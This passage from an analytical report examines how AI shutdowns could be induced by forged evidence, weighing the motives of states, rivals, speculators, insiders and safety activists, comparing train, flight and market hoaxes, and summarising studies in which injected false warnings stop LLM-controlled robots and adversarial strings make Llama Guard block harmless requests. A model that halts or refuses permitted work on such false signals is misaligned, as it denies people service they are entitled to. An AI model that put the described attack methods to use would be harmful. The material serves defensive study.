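In an AI version, a third country might forge evidence that an American company has lost control of a model. The US government might then halt the model, which would be an ordinary induced shutdown. But China might believe the evidence too, and could attack American data centres, since under MAIM a rival's loss of control is a reason for sabotage. The third country could also damage a data centre itself and leave traces pointing to China. American officials might find that easy to believe, since strategists have publicly predicted such attacks.

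The comparison with nuclear war understates how easily someone could induce a shutdown. A government can restore a model after a mistake, so it needs much less certainty to suspend one than to launch a missile. The evidence is also harder to trace, because radar can track a missile to its launch site but cannot show where a leaked log came from. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may not be sudden or observable, in which case outsiders would struggle to refute a false report of it.

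Turning a shutdown into a war would be much harder. The forger would have to deceive two governments, and at least one of them would have to attack rather than call the other. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A channel would help most if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence each would show the other. Without that agreement, China could not tell from an American assurance alone whether the model was under control.

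*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. For shutdowns, that would mean hospitals and banks could switch to another supplier's model within hours, so an attacker would gain much less from forcing a halt. But if halts are less disruptive, weaker evidence is enough to justify them, so people who fake incidents might succeed more often while achieving less each time.

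### Competitors, speculators and insiders

A commercial rival would want a halt that removes a competitor's product but leaves its own on sale. During the June halt, customers who needed Anthropic's best models had a reason to look elsewhere. But a forger can't easily control how widely the authorities react. Evidence alarming enough to stop one model might lead them to stop every model of similar ability, including the forger's. A company also has more to lose than a foreign intelligence service, because courts can punish its executives and seize its assets.

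A speculator who has bet against a company may not need a halt at all. If the rumour lowers the share price, the speculator can take the profit before anybody checks the evidence. Later exposure of the forgery would hurt the speculator only if it revealed who they were. Better checks by the halting authority would therefore do little to deter this kind of forger.

An insider could deceive colleagues more easily than any outsider could, because they know what genuine logs look like and who to send fake ones to. But few people have that knowledge, so investigators would have a short list of suspects. An insider with a grievance might accept that risk, since they may care more about causing disruption than about keeping their job.

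### The argument for a deliberate AI accident

Some people might want a halt because they believe AI is about to cause a catastrophe. They could see a staged accident as a small harm that prevents a much larger one.

The reasoning behind this predates the current AI debate. In 2020, an argument circulated among people concerned with catastrophic risk that survivable disasters can be worth having because they frighten societies into preparing for worse ones. In an accompanying simulation, about 37% of survivable disasters were severe enough to prompt a response, and each response removed 1% of the excess risk of further disasters, including fatal ones. Civilisations lasted longer on average when survivable disasters were more frequent. This result follows largely from the assumption that a response always makes the world safer.

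The author concluded that some disasters may not be worth preventing. They did not propose causing any, and said so when readers objected, but one reader raised the idea of faking a disaster. Chessen (2023) argued that a deliberate AI accident could alert the public to the danger.

A staged accident has a practical advantage over a real one in forcing a shutdown, because the people staging it can choose an event that points clearly to AI. The public has to believe that AI was responsible, and after a real disaster this may never be clear. If AI helped somebody create a new disease, for instance, investigators might not be able to tell it from a natural one.

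Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, rejected the idea in 2024 and called it a fringe theory. He drew on inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. McGuire proposed that people who encounter a weak form of an argument, and see it answered, become better at resisting a stronger form later. Yampolskiy thinks an AI accident that society survives could work the same way. People would remember that life went on despite the terrible warnings, and would take the next warning less seriously.

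Inoculation theory is about persuasion, so it supports the reply only by analogy. History offers examples for both sides. Governments tightened aviation security quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, yet preparations for the next pandemic remain modest. The Hugging Face break-in prompted a shutdown bill in the US Congress, but Britain still rejected a kill switch.

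Even an accident that alarmed everyone might not lead to a halt. After a cyberattack by an AI system, a government could decide that it needs more AI to defend itself. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reject even hoping for an accident, and expect most accidents to lead to confusion or blame for the wrong cause.

Exposure would do more damage to attackers who sincerely expect an AI catastrophe than to any others. They need people to believe warnings about AI, and a hoax in the name of safety would discredit those giving the warnings, whereas a hostile state loses little if Americans stop believing them. If exposure did three times as much harm to the cause as success did good, such hoaxes would have to succeed more than three times as often as they were exposed to help the cause on balance.

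### When the attack would pay

An attacker who weighs costs against gains should try only if

h × T × (g − d) > C + q × R.

On the left, h is the probability that the fake causes a halt, T is the length of the halt in days, and g and d are what the attacker gains and loses per day of the halt. On the right, C is the cost of preparing the fake, q is the probability of exposure, and R is the attacker's loss from the resulting punishment.

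Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a halt lasts 20 days and that the attacker gains $300 million a day and loses $50 million a day. The halt is then worth $5 billion to the attacker, as in the earlier game between forger and authority. If the fake costs $400 million to prepare and has a 20% chance of being exposed and drawing a $3 billion punishment, the total expected cost is $1 billion, so the attempt breaks even when the chance of a halt is 20%. The table uses a 40% chance of a halt and changes one other figure at a time.

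| Situation | Attacker's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 20-day halt, as described | $1.0 billion gain |
| The halt lasts 5 days | $0.5 billion loss |
| The attacker loses $200 million a day | $0.2 billion loss |
| The chance of exposure is 60% | $0.2 billion loss |
| Exposure brings no punishment | $1.6 billion gain |

With the other figures unchanged, the attacker needs the halt to last more than 10 days. The June shutdown lasted 18. Scope also matters, because OpenAI's internal pauses can cover a single activity, and an attacker gains little from stopping one research task. A government that can restore service quickly, or stop one function instead of a whole model, therefore makes the attack less attractive even if it is no better at spotting forgeries.

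Attackers may overlook their own dependence on the AI they want shut down. A country whose banks and hospitals used American models would suffer if it forced a halt to those models. A country with good models of its own would suffer less, unless the alarm led its own government to halt them too.

The last row describes an attacker that has nothing to lose from being caught, such as a state already at war. That attacker could also use ordinary sabotage, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The leading AI data centres are vulnerable to relatively cheap attacks, according to a report described in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In the example, a cyberattack with an 80% chance of stopping the same service for 10 days would be worth $2 billion on average before costs, the same as the fake. The choice would then depend on which was cheaper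 and which was more likely to be traced to the attacker.

Two attacks on energy companies suggest that a precautionary shutdown can do more damage than direct sabotage. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours. In 2021 criminals seeking a ransom attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations and fuel ran short across the region. Neither case involved AI or a faked emergency, and the criminals had actually compromised Colonial's computers.

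An attacker could also combine the two methods. A small intrusion would give investigators real evidence to find, and forged evidence could make the intrusion look like the work of an escaped model. This would be more convincing than forged documents alone but harder to deny, because a real break-in leaves its own traces.

The daily gain can also change from day to day. A state planning an invasion might value a halt of the other side's logistics software at almost nothing in an ordinary week and at billions of dollars on the first day of the invasion. In the example, a one-day halt would pay if that day were worth more than about $2.5 billion to the attacker. Authorities that can order a halt should therefore be most suspicious of an alarm that comes when even a short interruption would be useful to someone. But a real failure may also do the most harm at that moment, so timing alone can't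 show that an alarm is false.

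## Case reports: hoaxes and false signals that stopped trains, flights and markets

People have repeatedly stopped trains, aircraft and share trading with false signs of danger. None of these cases involved an AI system, so they bear on induced AI shutdowns only by analogy. But railways, police forces and aviation regulators have counted false alarms and measured delays, and India rewrote its rules for deciding which alarms to believe. Their records provide real figures where the theory relied on invented ones.

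### Polish trains and a stop signal anyone could send

In Poland, an emergency radio signal called Radio-Stop applies the brakes of every train in range. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites the cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik, which pointed out that the signal is unencrypted and requires no authentication. Trains therefore brake even when an unauthorized person sends it.

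On the night of August 25, 2023, somebody sent a false emergency signal in north-west Poland that delayed more than 20 trains. Railway staff heard the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that they stopped another 25 passenger trains the following Tuesday.

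The anthem is weak evidence of Russian involvement because anyone can play a recording. Police arrested two men in the north-eastern city of Białystok over three signals sent nearby on the Sunday morning. One was a police officer. His force dismissed him, and a court ordered three months' detention for both men, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, while Niebezpiecznik thought the culprits were probably pranksters. Cybersecurity Help's *Poland arrests two men in connection to railway hacking* quotes a senior security official who said there were no grounds at that stage to blame a foreign state. The signals were certainly deceptive, since there were no emergencies, but the arrests do not explain who sent the ones on the other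 side of the country.

August 2023 was also less unusual than the headlines suggested. Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) published the yearly totals in *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), its audit of crisis management on the railways.

| Period | Unauthorised Radio-Stop signals | Total train delay (minutes) | Delay per signal (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
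| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

Polish railways had been receiving more than one false stop signal a day for years, and each delayed trains by about two minutes on average. The delays stayed short because staff stop the trains first and check afterwards. The operator's then president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver contact each other immediately to check whether the signal came from their area. If it did not, the trains set off again within a few minutes. In AI terms, this is a provisional halt with a very short verification delay.

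In March 2022 an accidental software failure on the same network caused about 30 times the delay that NIK attributes to Radio-Stop misuse over nearly four years. A supplier had installed an update that miscoded the date in the computers of local control centres. The railway cancelled 457 trains, and the others ran late by a combined 128,579 minutes. Staff could not clear the failure with a radio call, because the control equipment really had stopped working.

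Accounts differ on whether the false signals were harmless. Merchel said that they did not affect safety. Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), said that a 57-year-old man had risked a large-scale disaster by halting trains on Wrocław's bridges for more than a year. Officers caught him in the city in April 2025 as he tried to stop another train. Staff could establish within minutes that each of his signals was false, but several agencies needed months of joint work to find him.

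Even a confession or an arrest may not establish the motive. In February 2026 a Moldovan man on a train carrying oil to Ukraine pulled its emergency brakes, so this was not a hoax. Psychiatrists found that he was insane at the time, but Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026) reports that the security agency is still investigating whether somebody gave him the idea.

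The railway has been slow to fix the signal. Radio Kraków's *Raport Najwyższej Izby Kontroli w sprawie bezpieczeństwa na kolei* reported that an earlier NIK audit had found almost 2,000 misuses of a railway warning system in five years. The operator responded to the later cases by checking whether locomotives in range had identification numbers, asking train companies for explanations and adding the threat to its register of hazards. The lasting remedy is a digital radio network called GSM-R. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced that GSM-R would cover about 1,500 of the country's roughly 19,000 km of line and greatly reduce the risk of unauthorised alarms.

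The new network also changes how an emergency stop works. *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego* (Pawlik, 2018) treats the move from area braking to a digital emergency call as an operational challenge in its own right. The call warns drivers but leaves them to apply the brakes, so the railway accepts somewhat slower emergency stops in exchange for better protection against fake signals.

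Radio-Stop is a borderline case of an induced shutdown, because the alarm signal is itself the command to stop and the sender doesn't have to persuade anybody. An AI halt would resemble it only if a company or government built a system that automatically stopped a model on receiving a certain alert. If that system accepted alerts from outside without proof of origin, the Polish figures suggest that false ones would be frequent.

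### Trains that may have faked their own faults

A separate Polish case, still unproven, looks more like a staged incident. Thirty trains belonging to the regional carrier Koleje Dolnośląskie would not run after maintenance, although they were in full working order. The manufacturer had lost the maintenance contract to a cheaper competitor. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* recounts that the competitor hired hackers to examine the software in the trains' control computers.

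The hackers concluded that the manufacturer might have programmed the faults deliberately. Some trains would stop working after more than ten days at coordinates that matched the workshops of rival repair companies. Others would fail after travelling a certain distance. The suspected motive was to win back the maintenance work. The manufacturer denies sabotage, and NIK has not investigated the matter.

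If the suspicion is right, the carrier lost the use of its trains because it believed a false story about why they had failed, and the story discredited a competitor. An AI company would find it hard to plant such a fault in a rival's model, since it does not write the rival's software. A contractor who maintains the system would have a better opportunity. The case also suggests looking for evidence in the code, because the maintenance company found nothing wrong with the trains themselves and made progress only when somebody read their software.

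### Bomb threats against Indian airlines

On October 14, 2024, an Air India flight with 258 people on board received a bomb threat shortly after leaving Mumbai for New York. A government security committee instructed the airline to divert the flight to Delhi, according to The Hitavada's *Three international flights from Mumbai get hoax bomb threats* (2024). Two IndiGo flights that were also threatened left several hours late. Police found nothing suspicious on any of the three. The New York flight had to dump more than 100 tonnes of fuel to land safely, and Business Standard valued the fuel at 10 million rupees, or about $120,000.

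Hundreds more threats followed, mostly from anonymous accounts on X. Singapore sent two fighter jets to escort an Air India Express plane away from populated areas, and a flight from Delhi to Chicago landed in Canada as a precaution, according to BBC's *Hoax bomb threats spark panic for Indian airlines*. Michigan Public's *6 Indian airline flights declare emergencies amid spate of fake bomb threats* (2024) reported that six Indian aircraft declared emergencies within half an hour on one Tuesday that month. India's aviation minister later told parliament that the threats were hoaxes and that nobody had detected an actual threat at any Indian airport or on any aircraft (Ministry of Civil Aviation, *Establishment of New Protocols for Airline Security*, 2024).

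The hoaxes worked because of how India classified threats. A Bomb Threat Assessment Committee of officials from the security regulator, the police, the airport and the airline meets at a designated airport and decides whether a threat is "specific" or "non-specific". A specific threat sets off the full procedure, in which the aircraft diverts or goes to an isolated bay, and staff search it and check the passengers and their bags again. A security officer quoted in Rediff's *New rules* (2024) said the committees used to classify threats as specific if they named flight numbers. But airlines publish their flight numbers, so a hoaxer could easily make a threat look serious by including one.

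On October 19, five days after the New York diversion, the regulator issued new guidelines requiring the committee to establish who made a threat, whether they belong to a terrorist or banned organisation, and what their motive might be. The committee also considers whether political or social events in India or abroad could explain the threat and whether an important person is on the flight. It examines the account that posted the threat, including whether the platform has verified it, whether its owner is anonymous and whether it has threatened other flights.

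Within days, on the night of October 21, committees at seven airports considered threats that one account had posted against 30 flights and declared all of them hoaxes or non-specific, according to The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines* (2024). By October 30 the committees had dismissed threats to more than 400 flights, which the officer said had spared passengers, airlines and security agencies a lot of trouble.

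The question about repeated threats probably helped most in identifying hoaxes. Someone who had hidden a bomb on one aircraft would have little reason to name 29 others, so a long list of targets is good evidence of a hoax. The other questions are weaker. A real informant might also use an anonymous account, and hoaxers can read the published criteria and change how they present a threat. The questions about political events and important passengers could even help a well-prepared hoaxer, who can choose a day and a flight that fit them.

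These questions all concern the message and its sender rather than whether there is a bomb on the aircraft, because a search would cause much of the disruption the committee is trying to avoid, particularly once the plane is in the air. An authority assessing an alarm about an AI model may be better placed, because it can check network traffic records while the model keeps running.

The guidelines also sped up the committee by letting its members meet online over a secure platform as soon as a threat arrives, but only until they can assemble in the control room. Officials evidently decided that waiting for everyone to reach the airport was too slow, but that an online meeting could not replace meeting in person. Authorities with the power to halt AI systems will face the same choice if the people they need to consult work in different cities.

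A national committee has limited control over an international flight. Singapore decided on its own to send fighters, and the pilots of another flight chose to land in Frankfurt as a precaution. A hoax can therefore succeed by convincing the most cautious decision-maker, even if the committee in India doubts it. The same would apply to an AI model available in many countries, because any one government could order a halt for its own users.

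#### What the hoaxes cost

An airline official gave Rediff (2024) a rough cost estimate of 15 million rupees for each disrupted domestic flight and 50 to 55 million for each international one. Using an average of 35 million rupees, the news agency put the total for the first 170 or so threatened flights at about 6 billion rupees, or $71 million. That is probably too high, because it assumes that every threat caused a full disruption, and the committees had already dismissed 30 of the threats by then. The average also gives domestic and international flights equal weight, though the airlines may not have received equal numbers of threats against each.

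The number of threats is uncertain too. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Threats to Airlines* (2025) counts 71 in 2023, 728 in 2024 and 15 in the first two months of 2025. But Mint's *Bomb threats* (2024), also citing official data, gives 999 for 2024 up to mid-November, including 666 in October alone. Neither explains the difference. Both show a surge in 2024, and based on the ministry's figures, threats seem to have fallen back to around seven or eight a month in early 2025, close to the 2023 rate.

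#### Whether the new rules put passengers at risk

India's record can't be used to estimate how many real bombs the new procedure would miss, because it contains no real bombs. The committee's decision is demanding because even a small chance of a real bomb can justify a disruption. Suppose a disruption costs $420,000 and a bomb on an airliner would cost $1 billion, a round figure chosen only for illustration. Under the earlier rule of halting when p exceeds H/L, the committee should act whenever the chance of a real bomb is greater than about 1 in 2,400.

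Even if all 728 threats in 2024 were false, the share of such threats that are real could still be as high as about 1 in 240, at 95% confidence. The true upper limit is higher, because many of the threats came from the same accounts and so were not independent. A long run of false alarms therefore does not justify ignoring the next one. The committee needs evidence about the particular threat, such as a single account naming 30 aircraft.

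Authorities deciding whether to halt AI systems will have even less evidence to identify a hoax, since they are unlikely to receive 30 simultaneous threats that reveal one.

#### What happened to the hoaxers

The threats continued after the committees began dismissing them, although the theory predicts that fakes should become rarer when they stop causing halts. More than 170 flights had received threats by October 22 and more than 510 by October 30, and the daily rate had roughly doubled. Some hoaxers may not have known about the new procedure, and others may have wanted attention and cared little whether a plane was diverted. An attacker of either kind would keep sending false AI alarms after they stopped causing shutdowns, and investigators would still have to spend time on each one.

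Police arrested 13 people in 2024 over the hoaxes, according to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. In December the government changed the law to prohibit anyone from communicating false information that endangers an aircraft or airport, causes panic or disrupts flights (Ministry of Civil Aviation, *Aircraft Security Amendment Rules 2024*, 2024). Until then the authorities had relied on general criminal law.

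BOOM's *Government Introduces Strict Penalties for Hoax Bomb Threats to Flights* reported that the new penalty is 100,000 rupees (about $1,200) for an individual, rising to 10 million rupees for an organisation with more than 300 employees. The individual fine is roughly 1/350 of the estimated cost of one disrupted flight. Another new rule lets the head of the security regulator bar people from boarding, and a lawyer quoted in Rediff's *Aircraft Security Rules Amended* thought the regulator could use it to create its own no-fly list. Such a list might deter someone in India who likes to travel, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

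Threats fell in early 2025, after the new assessments, the arrests and the change in the law. Those measures may have caused the drop, or the hoaxers may have lost interest once the news coverage faded, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

### Drone sightings at Gatwick

On the evening of December 19, 2018, London's Gatwick airport closed the only runway it was using after a security officer reported drones. Further sightings kept it shut for most of the next 33 hours, during one of the busiest periods of the year. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers. EasyJet alone put its losses at £15 million.

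Nobody has publicly shown that this was a deception or identified anyone responsible. Sussex Police counted 129 reported sightings, 109 of them from witnesses it considered credible, and concluded that at least two drones had been flying. But a senior detective had said during the investigation that there might never have been a drone. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. The force closed the investigation in September 2019 without identifying a suspect.

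Police may have prolonged the alarm by launching their own drones to search for the intruder. The chief constable acknowledged that some witnesses might have seen those drones. Investigators of a suspected AI escape could cause similar confusion if others mistook traces of their scans and test programs for the missing model.

Gatwick reopened after the army brought in anti-drone equipment, which made flying acceptable even if the reports of drones were true. Proving that the sky was empty would not have been enough, because a drone could always come back. The airport then spent about £5 million on its own detection and defence systems, and the government widened the drone no-fly zone around airports. A government that could not rule out a hidden copy of an AI model might likewise restore service once it had a way to limit what the copy could do.

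The problem has since returned on a larger scale. In September 2025, Copenhagen's airport closed for nearly four hours after reports of large drones. Before anyone had identified the operators, Denmark's prime minister called the incident the most serious attack so far on the country's critical infrastructure. An authority that has publicly called an incident an attack will find it harder to admit later that the evidence was poor.

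### The false news that moved Wall Street

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

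The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. In 2016 American prosecutors charged two alleged members over a hacking campaign that included the hoax. The deception is certain and the attribution is fairly strong, although the charges alone don't prove it.

No authority ordered a halt. The fall was too small to trigger the stock exchanges' circuit-breakers, which require a drop of 7%. Traders and automated trading programs independently sold or withdrew their offers to buy. An AI scare could happen the same way if thousands of businesses disconnected a model because of a news report, before any official made a decision.

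Readers who checked where the message came from would have found the agency's genuine account. Twitter introduced an extra login check the following month. This made accounts harder to steal but could not show whether a message was true. Similarly, a forged log would pass a check of its signature if the forger had obtained the AI company's signing key.

The $136 billion is a poor measure of the damage because the market recovered most of it within minutes, and what some investors lost by selling at too low a price, others gained by buying. The delays at Gatwick and on Indian airlines permanently wasted fuel and the time of crews and passengers. An AI halt would also cause permanent losses, since a hospital that lost its scheduling system for a day couldn't recover that day once the system was restored.

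### How closely the cases resemble an AI halt

| Case | Was it a deception? | How long it lasted | Known cost | Resemblance to an AI halt | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Radio-Stop signals | Yes, but most senders are unknown | Usually minutes | About 2 minutes of delay per signal | An automatic rule stops the system before anyone checks | The signal is itself the command to stop |
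| Polish trains that failed after maintenance | Suspected, unproven | Until specialists examined the software | No reliable total | An apparent fault hides human interference | The suspect wrote the software |
| Indian bomb threats | Yes | Hours for a disrupted flight | Roughly $420,000 per disrupted flight | A committee judges a claim under time pressure | Hundreds of threats made the pattern visible |
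| Gatwick drones | Unknown | About 33 hours | £15 million for one airline | Nobody can prove that the danger is absent | Witnesses reported a physical object |
| Associated Press tweet | Yes | Minutes | $136 billion in market value, soon recovered | Users react before officials do | Trading continued, and nobody ordered a halt |

The length of each stoppage depended heavily on how quickly someone could refute the alarm. A Polish dispatcher can check with a driver by radio, but searching an aircraft takes hours. At Gatwick, no search could have proved that the drones were gone for good. A forged AI log might be as easy to dismiss as a false Radio-Stop signal if the company can compare it with the original. An allegation of hidden copies is more like the Gatwick case, because a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

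An AI company's denial would also be harder to believe than the Associated Press's was. The agency could end the scare by disowning the message, because nobody suspected it of hiding an explosion at the White House. A company accused of losing control of its model has an obvious reason to deny it, so officials may keep the model offline until someone else confirms the denial.

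## Experiments that stop AI systems with false safety warnings

Researchers have stopped AI systems in the laboratory by giving them false signs of danger. In these experiments, the AI system itself acts as the halting authority: it receives a warning, decides whether to believe it, and stops or carries on. The results are direct evidence of how AI models react to faked warnings, but they apply to governments and companies only by analogy, because no official or manager in the experiments decides whether to halt anything.

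### False warnings to household robots

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a home robot controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. At each decision, the model received a realistic picture of a room, a transcript of audio from the robot's microphone, the conversation so far, and a task such as fetching a baby's bottle. It chose one of 25 actions, which included picking something up, alerting a person and stopping. The researchers inserted a false warning into the transcript and recorded which action the model chose.

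The researchers wrote 15 warnings of no more than about five words each. Some ordered the robot to stop, in English or Chinese, and others described a hazard. All were ordinary things to shout in an emergency, so an attacker would not need to know anything about the model. The four models were Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B.

The study shows what instructions a model would generate for a robot, but a physical robot might have other sensors or controls that override them. No real machine stopped in the study, unlike in the protests that have immobilised robotaxis.

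Steinberg and Gal measured hard stops and disruption. In a hard stop, the model orders the robot to stop everything. Disruption includes hard stops and any other response that holds up the task, such as calling a person over for no reason or acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the work. Even without a false warning, Qwen disrupted the task in roughly 10% to 60% of trials, depending on its instructions, and InternVL did so in fewer than 4%. Measuring the effect of a false warning therefore requires subtracting this baseline from the disruption rate.

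When models had no defensive instructions, the five most effective warnings caused a hard stop in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Most of the other warnings were much weaker. Across all models and instructions, the most effective warning caused a hard stop 33.9% of the time and the least effective 1.7%. Direct orders to stop generally worked better than descriptions of a hazard.

How the model received speech also affected how often false warnings caused hard stops. In one arrangement, the owner's voice and background speech arrived in a single stream. In another, labels marked the owner as verified and other speakers as unknown. In a third, the owner's instructions arrived as text through a separate channel. False warnings caused hard stops in 4.9% to 14.0% of trials in the two audio arrangements and 2.2% to 3.9% in the text arrangement. Labelling speakers more than halved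 the rate for InternVL but did not clearly help the other three models. The paper is inconsistent about whether the false warning in the text arrangement was sound or text, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from giving the owner a separate channel.

#### Several warnings from one source

The detailed results show that the study's 98.3% success rate comes from a test in which Gemini received three different warnings at a single decision, although the introduction attributes it to conversations of several turns. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that make AI systems slow or unavailable, cites the figure simply as a rate of hard stops. In the four-turn conversations, hard stops peaked at 87.0% and disruption at 99.5%, both for Qwen without defensive instructions.

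In those conversations, Qwen made hard stops about three times as often as it did in isolated decisions, and InternVL more than four times as often, so the conversations did not make the models more sceptical. The models could see their earlier replies, and having already reasoned about danger seems to have made them more likely to stop. Four turns may be too few for a model to learn that the warnings never come true, and Steinberg and Gal propose testing conversations of 50 turns or more.

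They also compared repeating one warning with sending different ones. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a hard stop when they used the six most effective warnings.

| Warnings at one decision | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| The same one twice | 75.0 | 69.4 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Two different | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
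| The same one three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Three different | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |

Different warnings worked more often than repeated ones for every model. Two different warnings worked 1.0 to 2.0 times as often as the same warning twice, and three different ones worked 1.2 to 2.7 times as often as the same one three times. These results support neither of the ranges the paper gives for this advantage, which are 2 to 4 times in one place and 2 to 8 times in another. The paper also uses "2–4×" for the difference between the audio and text arrangements, where it fits better.

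Steinberg and Gal think the models treated different warnings as corroborating each other. When a model stopped after two different warnings, its written reasoning mentioned at least two kinds of signal 63.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning. Pairing a hazard warning with an order to stop also worked slightly better than pairing two orders to stop (31.3% against 28.0%), even though hazard warnings were much less effective alone. This result makes it less likely that variety works only by giving the attacker more chances to find an effective phrase. They still call corroboration a hypothesis, because confirming it would require studying the models' internals.

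If this explanation is right, the models made the same mistake as a voting rule that counts several alarms separately when one forgery set them all off. All the warnings came through the same microphone, but the models treated them as independent. India's aviation committees drew the opposite conclusion when one account threatened 30 flights, and took the number of threats as a sign of a hoax. An official who receives a leaked log, a worried email and a screenshot on the same afternoon could see them as corroboration or as signs of a hoax, and the experiment can't show which is more likely.

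#### Claims the robot could check

Warnings that the robot could compare with the picture rarely stopped it. A reported spill on the floor caused a hard stop in 2.4% of trials and a reported child coming near in 2.0%, while a reported fault inside the motor did so in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal explain that a camera can see a floor but not the inside of a motor. That can't fully explain the difference, because a camera can't see leaking gas either, and the gas warning caused a hard stop in only 3.8% of trials.

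The gas warning, however, caused more disruption than any other. With a single audio stream, it delayed the task in 59.0% of trials, although the robot seldom stopped completely. Even the spill warning delayed the task in 23.6%, though some of those delays would have happened without it. A claim that is easy to check may therefore delay a task without stopping it.

#### Telling the robot to be careful

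Six sets of instructions were meant to make the models harder to fool. The averages below cover all four models and the five most effective warnings.

| Instruction | Hard stops, average | Hard stops, worst model | Any disruption, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 84% | 72% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 58% | 94% | 70% |
| Check the claim against the camera | 31% | 71% | 50% |
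| Slow down and ask a person instead of stopping | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 34% | 42% |
| Ignore all warnings from audio | 12% | 30% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 9% | 30% | 41% |

Every instruction reduced hard stops on average, but some increased them in particular models. Telling InternVL to check the camera raised its hard stops from 45% to 71%. The registered-voice rule raised Qwen's from 84% to 94%. That rule was unlikely to work well because a model reading a transcript can't identify the speaker's voice. Waiting for three signals reduced hard stops the most on average, but an attacker who knew the rule could send three signals.

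The defences reduced hard stops much more than disruption. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences changed the form of the disruption without removing it, which is too harsh on some of them. A robot that follows the instruction to slow down and ask a person counts as disrupted when it asks. That is close to a provisional halt, and many owners would prefer it to a robot that either freezes or ignores warnings. Qwen was disrupted in 98% of trials under the instruction to ignore audio warnings, usually because it kept acknowledging the warning. That was only 31.5 percentage points above its rate with no false warning, so most of the disruption came from the instruction itself.

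The more serious problem was in real emergencies, where all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards when told to ignore audio warnings. GPT-5-Nano had the fewest false hard stops under that instruction in single-decision tests (1.7%), but it responded to only 0.6% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal state that every defence that reduced the attacks also weakened the response to real hazards, though they give figures only for this instruction, the strictest. Their broader claim is plausible because the false warnings used the same words as genuine ones, but the paper doesn't show how much the milder instructions weakened the response.

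Removing a model's safety training did not solve the problem either. A version of Qwen without the training to refuse dangerous requests made hard stops in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version, and was much less reliable when nobody was attacking it. At least in Qwen, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

Steinberg and Gal recommend authenticating speakers before their words reach the model and leaving critical stops to separate safety equipment, but they tested neither measure. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, also recommends tracing where inputs come from, because a check just before the robot acts may come too late to keep it working. Poland's railway is making a similar change by replacing a stop signal that anyone can send.

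### Safeguards that block harmless requests

The robot study extended earlier research on chatbots. In 2024 most work on attacking AI safeguards was about getting a model to do something harmful. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) asked in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* whether an attacker could instead make a safeguard block people who had done nothing wrong.

One experiment tested Llama Guard 3, a separate AI model that screens requests before a chatbot answers them. Adding a meaningless-looking string of about 30 characters to users' requests made it block more than 97% of safe ones. To achieve this rate, the attacker had to know the filter's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, and needed a way to alter what users sent, for example by compromising their software. Without the parameters, the attack blocked 51% to 87% of requests, depending on where the string was placed.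 Against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, it never blocked more than 16%.

Attempts to fix the filter involved the same trade-off as the robots' instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences, which made the attack less successful. But with these defences, the filter caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of ordinary requests when there was no attack.

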